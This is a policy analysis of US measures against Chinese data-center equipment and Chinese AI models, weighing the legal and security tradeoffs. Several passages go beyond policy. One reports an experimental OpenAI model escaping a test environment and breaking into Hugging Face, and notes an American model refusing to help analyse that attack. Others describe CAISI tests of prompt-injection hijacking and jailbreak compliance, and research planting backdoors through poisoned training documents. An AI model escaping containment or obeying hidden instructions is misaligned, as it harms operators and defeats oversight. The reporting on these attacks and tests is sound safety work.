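Cannon later gave a similar but gentler account. She said Kessler had decided he wanted a political appointee and had offered her another senior job in the bureau, which she turned down. She would have preferred a more aggressive approach to China but understood why Kessler wanted someone who supported the truce, and she described their disagreement as respectful. She also said the bureau had lost a "tremendous number" of people, which would limit what OICTS could do even with a director eager to act.

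One of Cannon's deputies had gone on administrative leave shortly before she resigned. The bureau said the staffing changes would strengthen the office. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren, took them as a sign that standing up to China was not a priority. They wrote to Lutnick on February 12 to ask who had ordered the removals and whether they had stalled investigations, according to *Warner, Warren Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials* (2026), from Warner's office.

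### The FCC steps in

Commerce has shown no public sign of reviving any of the paused measures. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Cannon said in her interview that OICTS had not taken any "new big public actions". She pointed instead to the FCC, which had taken up several of the same problems by issuing rules on drones and routers and proposing one on telecommunications providers.

Most electronic devices that can emit radio signals need FCC authorization before companies may import or sell them. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and new models of that equipment cannot get authorization. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of blocking new equipment "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind".

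The FCC's approach also has a diplomatic advantage, as Cannon explained. An ICTS rule has to name the foreign adversary, while the FCC's drone and router rules apply to all foreign manufacturers. The FCC can then exempt suppliers it trusts, as it did for some non-Chinese drones in January 2026, so the restrictions end up falling mainly on Chinese companies without the agency having to name China at the start.

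By the summer, the FCC was restricting equipment that matters to data centers. On July 28, it announced a ban on imports of Chinese power inverters and of new humanoid and four-legged robots, according to Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026). Three weeks later, it narrowed the inverter ban to grid-connected models that can communicate with other devices or be fitted with a part that does, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). The narrower ban fits the security concern better, because nobody can remotely switch off an inverter that cannot communicate.

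The FCC was also drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) said instead that the administration was weighing the plan. In September, the FCC finished a separate rule that tightened its authorization requirements but left out transceivers, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026). The FCC could still ban imports, which would require a separate addition to the Covered List.

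An FCC listing normally blocks only new models, so a data center can keep its installed equipment and go on buying models that are already authorized. An ICTS ban can go further and cover the use of older models and updates to them. The FCC has begun to address part of this gap for drones. Akin's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency asked for comments on limiting imports and sales of models it had already approved.

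### Whether to act now or wait

Critics of the delay argue that the problem gets harder to fix every month. The real-estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle expects American data-center capacity to grow by nearly 120 percent by 2030, and operators are choosing equipment for the new data centers now. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, found it "ironic" that the United States was trying to escape China's leverage over rare earths while letting China gain leverage over data centers and AI.

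Feith's phrase describes a possibility, and the public evidence does not show that China controls any American data center. The argument about cost is stronger. Sherman points to the federal program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. Many carriers, especially rural ones, were still using the equipment years later. Removing components from a working data center could be similarly slow and expensive.

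One argument for restraint is that China could retaliate. Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, told Reuters that Beijing regards an end to new technology restrictions as part of any stable relationship. She said China's hold on rare earths "ties the president's hands" because Beijing has shown it will use that leverage. Cannon, who favored tougher action, also accepted that new Chinese export controls could disrupt supply chains across many important industries. A transceiver ban would also hurt buyers, since demand is rising fast and, as Kwon notes, they would struggle to replace Chinese suppliers quickly.

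Cannon described how the Biden administration tried to avoid retaliation. Commerce published an early notice and then a proposed rule, which gave China time to object, and American officials explained the final decision privately just before its release. They also pointed out that China restricts foreign technology in similar ways. China did not respond severely to the vehicle rule, but it had not yet used rare earths so forcefully in the trade war, and the same approach might not work now.

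Waiting makes more sense if the United States uses the time to find other sources of rare earths. Otherwise, when the truce ends, China will have the same leverage and American data centers will contain more Chinese equipment.

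## Chinese AI models from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Commerce reportedly drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese AI models in the summer of 2025, but other officials in the Trump administration stopped them. The idea returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performs almost as well as the best American models. By late November, the federal government had barred DeepSeek's models from many of its own systems but had not restricted private companies' use of any Chinese model.

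### Proposals since 2025

DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters (weights) and run it. The US government's first steps applied to its own computers. The Commerce Department told its staff not to download or open DeepSeek's apps and websites, according to The Daily Star's *US Commerce Department bans DeepSeek on government devices*. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all imports of Chinese AI through a new law rather than under the ICTS authority.

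That summer, Commerce circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its "authorities to secure domestic supply chains" against Chinese open-source models, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The description fits the ICTS authority, although Axios did not name it and Commerce has not published the drafts. The White House separately considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation killed both ideas.

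Another option was the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. By June 2026 the administration still had not listed them, because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. A listing would not have stopped Americans from using DeepSeek. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, but the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

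Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Officials floated sanctions, Entity List additions, a new IEEPA emergency covering Chinese models, and warnings from intelligence agencies. Much of their anger was about *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the timing made any influence from Fable 5 unlikely, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Distillation would be a weak basis for an ICTS ban in any case, because Commerce has to show that a transaction creates a security risk, and how a developer trained a model is little evidence of that.

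In August, the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for reviewing AI systems before release. Its approach to Chinese open models was "far from resolved", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, as the Select Committee on the CCP announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

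Most recently, the Treasury Department and Kratsios's office have discussed making private companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing, as new restrictions might. Reuters could not tell whether the plan was gaining support.

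On November 20, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations on American companies' use of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) describes several, including an American open-weight program, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of the recommendations in Smalley's account invokes the ICTS authority. Commerce could still try to use it for the infrastructure ban, which would affect private operators, because the 2019 order names harm to critical infrastructure as a ground for acting.

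### The industry's response

Companies began to organize against restrictions within a week of Kimi K3's debut. On July 22, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that losing access to models available abroad would "function as a tax on intelligence". Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies published a letter defending open-weight models as a source of competition and safety. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* criticizes the letter for never mentioning China and so avoiding the question of whether Chinese models carry risks of their own.

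The startups are right that a ban would raise some companies' costs. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens (the small units of text a model produces) for Kimi K3, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable. DeepSeek V4 costs 87 cents per million. The startups' other evidence is less direct. According to the Atlantic Council, their letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models, a category that includes American ones. Switching may also be easier than the letters imply. The delivery company DoorDash told House investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

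Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Three days after it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a general ban but endorsed controls based on what a model can do and how people could misuse it, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Amodei also called for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". *Regulate, Don't Ban* objects that Anthropic's approach could remove Chinese competitors based on unproven distillation claims. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including its own.

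*Regulate, Don't Ban* mainly proposes that every capable model be required to pass the same tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Chinese models that passed could stay on the market. This would be fairer than judging models by nationality, and a recent incident supports it. An experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. Hugging Face then analyzed the attack with a Zhipu model because an American one had refused to help. But the 2019 order covers only technology linked to a foreign adversary, so Commerce could not use it to require tests for all models, and universal testing would probably need a new law.

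### A plan to restrict hosting and API traffic

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 paper by a former State Department official, contains the most specific public plan for using the ICTS authority. It proposes that Commerce bar American firms from hosting Chinese models and from routing traffic to Chinese APIs, the interfaces through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The paper opposes an immediate ban and calls for testing first, because restrictions without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

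Commerce could then act against one developer at a time, as it did with Kaspersky. The article suggests singling out developers such as Moonshot for their ties to Chinese security services. The regulations don't require such ties, since they cover any company headquartered in China, but proof of them would make a ban easier to defend. A case against Moonshot would still leave its rivals' models on the market, and Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems.

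The alternative is a class-wide rule like the one for vehicles, with test results determining which models, developers and uses it restricts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would do the testing. It tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 took only days to publish. The article estimates that CAISI would need about $60 million a year to test Chinese models regularly and do its other work. Even with that money, officials would have to decide how to treat modified versions, which can behave differently from the model CAISI tested.

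In April, before Kimi K3 existed, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Commerce could use the 2019 order to make sites such as Hugging Face document where models come from and scan them for tampering. Fedasiuk also suggested extending the power behind the vehicle rule to require models on American cloud services to pass safety tests. Commerce would have to limit both measures to models linked to foreign adversaries. Fedasiuk rejected a general ban as unenforceable and warned that it could catch thousands of derivative models whose developers have no connection to Chinese security services.

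### Risks that local hosting removes and leaves

People who use a Chinese model through its developer's app or API send their questions to a company that Chinese law can compel to assist the intelligence services. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words and may include a company's private code. Running downloaded weights on American servers stops this flow of data and prevents the developer from altering the model remotely or shutting it off. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology quoted by Semafor, therefore argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server.

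But a company that downloads the weights also gets any flaws in them. CAISI tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running the most secure DeepSeek model in the test were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running American models. In a separate test, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using common jailbreaking techniques, which phrase prompts to defeat a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests and the American models with 8 percent. These figures apply only to the versions that CAISI tested. Notebookcheck reported that Kimi K3 also had weak safeguards and did not refuse to help build attack tools in a government test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser.

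The hijacking result is the better argument for restricting hosting, because it concerns harm to the American company using the model. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download its weights and run it privately, whether or not American cloud companies host it.

The security firm CrowdStrike studied whether political details in a prompt affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Without such details, about 19 percent of its answers contained severe security flaws. The rate rose to about 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The pattern comes from the model itself, so running R1 on an American server would not remove it. However, the study does not show that anyone deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, and most American companies have little reason to mention Tibet in a coding request.

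A developer could also hide a *backdoor*, a harmful behavior that appears only after a particular input. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one in a model with 13 billion parameters. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor, so the danger is hard to rule out. However, neither Fedasiuk nor *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a case in which a Chinese developer planted one.

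CAISI has also found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, in several languages. Companies can reduce this by retraining the models. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told the news agency that it had "substantially retrained" one of Alibaba's Qwen models for accuracy and neutrality. Commerce would be unwise to base a ban on CAISI's finding, because doing so would support the claim that the government was regulating information.

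### A person using DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's app easily meets most of the legal test. The user accepts DeepSeek's terms and sends data to its servers, and Commerce's rules expressly cover a foreign interest in a service contract, even if the service is free. DeepSeek is headquartered in China, and its app fits the regulations' definition of a connected software application. The regulations are clear on these points, although no court has applied them to a chatbot.

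Users could argue that IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers a chatbot's answers, because they are importing written text and judges protected TikTok's videos on the same basis. The government could credibly respond that TikTok carried videos people had already made, while a chatbot produces an answer only after someone asks for it. The Treasury Department's sanctions rules have long limited the exception to materials that already exist in full at the time of the transaction. If a court accepted that reading, a chatbot's answers would probably fall outside the exception. A First Amendment challenge would also be weaker than the one over WeChat, because Americans have many other chatbots available.

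Commerce could order Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app and could forbid American companies from routing requests to DeepSeek's servers. Determined users could still reach the website through a foreign connection, and developers could reach the API through an intermediary abroad, but a ban could still sharply reduce the American data that DeepSeek receives.

### A US cloud company hosting Kimi K3

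Kimi K3's license lets most people use the weights for free, but large hosting businesses must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. The terms, published with *Kimi-K3*, require this of any company that sells access to language models and gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. This threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so every major American cloud company exceeds it. Companies that use the model only internally need no agreement.

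This agreement gives Commerce a much clearer foreign property interest. Interconnected reports that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. Once a cloud company signs a contract with Moonshot, it becomes "harder to argue there's no transacting going on", and the regulations support that conclusion.

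The contract does not remove the informational-materials problem. The statute protects imports of information "whether commercial or otherwise", so a company can pay for the information without losing the exception. It is still unsettled whether the exception covers model weights. A cloud company would argue that it does, because weights are a published digital file and the statute protects information in any format. Commerce would probably answer, as it did for car software, that the exception covers only expressive material and that weights are a working part of a machine. That answer is less convincing for a language model, whose main function is to produce text, than for software that reports a car's location.

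Commerce could also argue that it was regulating a hosting service inside the United States, not the import of the weights. The judges in the TikTok cases rejected a similar distinction, but another court might see a computing service as further removed from publishing than a video app.

A hosting ban would be fairly easy to enforce against the large cloud companies, which are few and publish lists of the models they offer. It would also affect most potential users of Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few customers to run it on their own equipment because of the computing cost. Some could move to foreign hosts, but Commerce could also forbid American companies to buy the service from them. Smaller Chinese models would be much harder to keep out, because many more companies can run them without a cloud provider.

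### Airbnb running altered Qwen models

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. Airbnb told House investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

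The original models have a clear link to China, because the 2019 order covers technology that a Chinese company designed or developed, even if the company has no continuing role. Whether Alibaba still has a property interest in them is much less clear. The government would probably point to Alibaba's copyright in the weights and the license attached to them, since Commerce's rules cover indirect interests of any nature. Airbnb could reply that Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of the models and has no control over that use. Airbnb might also dispute the copyright, because an automated training process produces the weights and American copyright law requires a human author. No court has settled these questions.

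A ban would also be hard to apply to modified models like Airbnb's. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. Commerce would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American. Its vehicle rule offers Airbnb little help, because the rule's open-source exemption doesn't apply when a company keeps its modifications private.

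The informational-materials exception would be a stronger defense for Airbnb than for a cloud company with a Moonshot contract, because Airbnb obtained a published file with no service attached. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, argues that a true download ban "may not even be lawful". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, adds that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. Commerce could try to avoid the problem by banning commercial use but not downloads. Airbnb would then argue that a right to import information is worth little without a right to use it, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

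*Test, Standardize, Restrict* concedes that even a lawful ban could not recall weights that companies have already downloaded. Enforcement would also be difficult. Airbnb's arrangement, for example, produces no payments to Alibaba that investigators could trace. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is "hard to track". Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A large company would probably obey a ban anyway because of the penalties and Commerce's power to demand records. A small company could rename its model and keep using it, but it would take a new legal risk each time it downloaded a later version.
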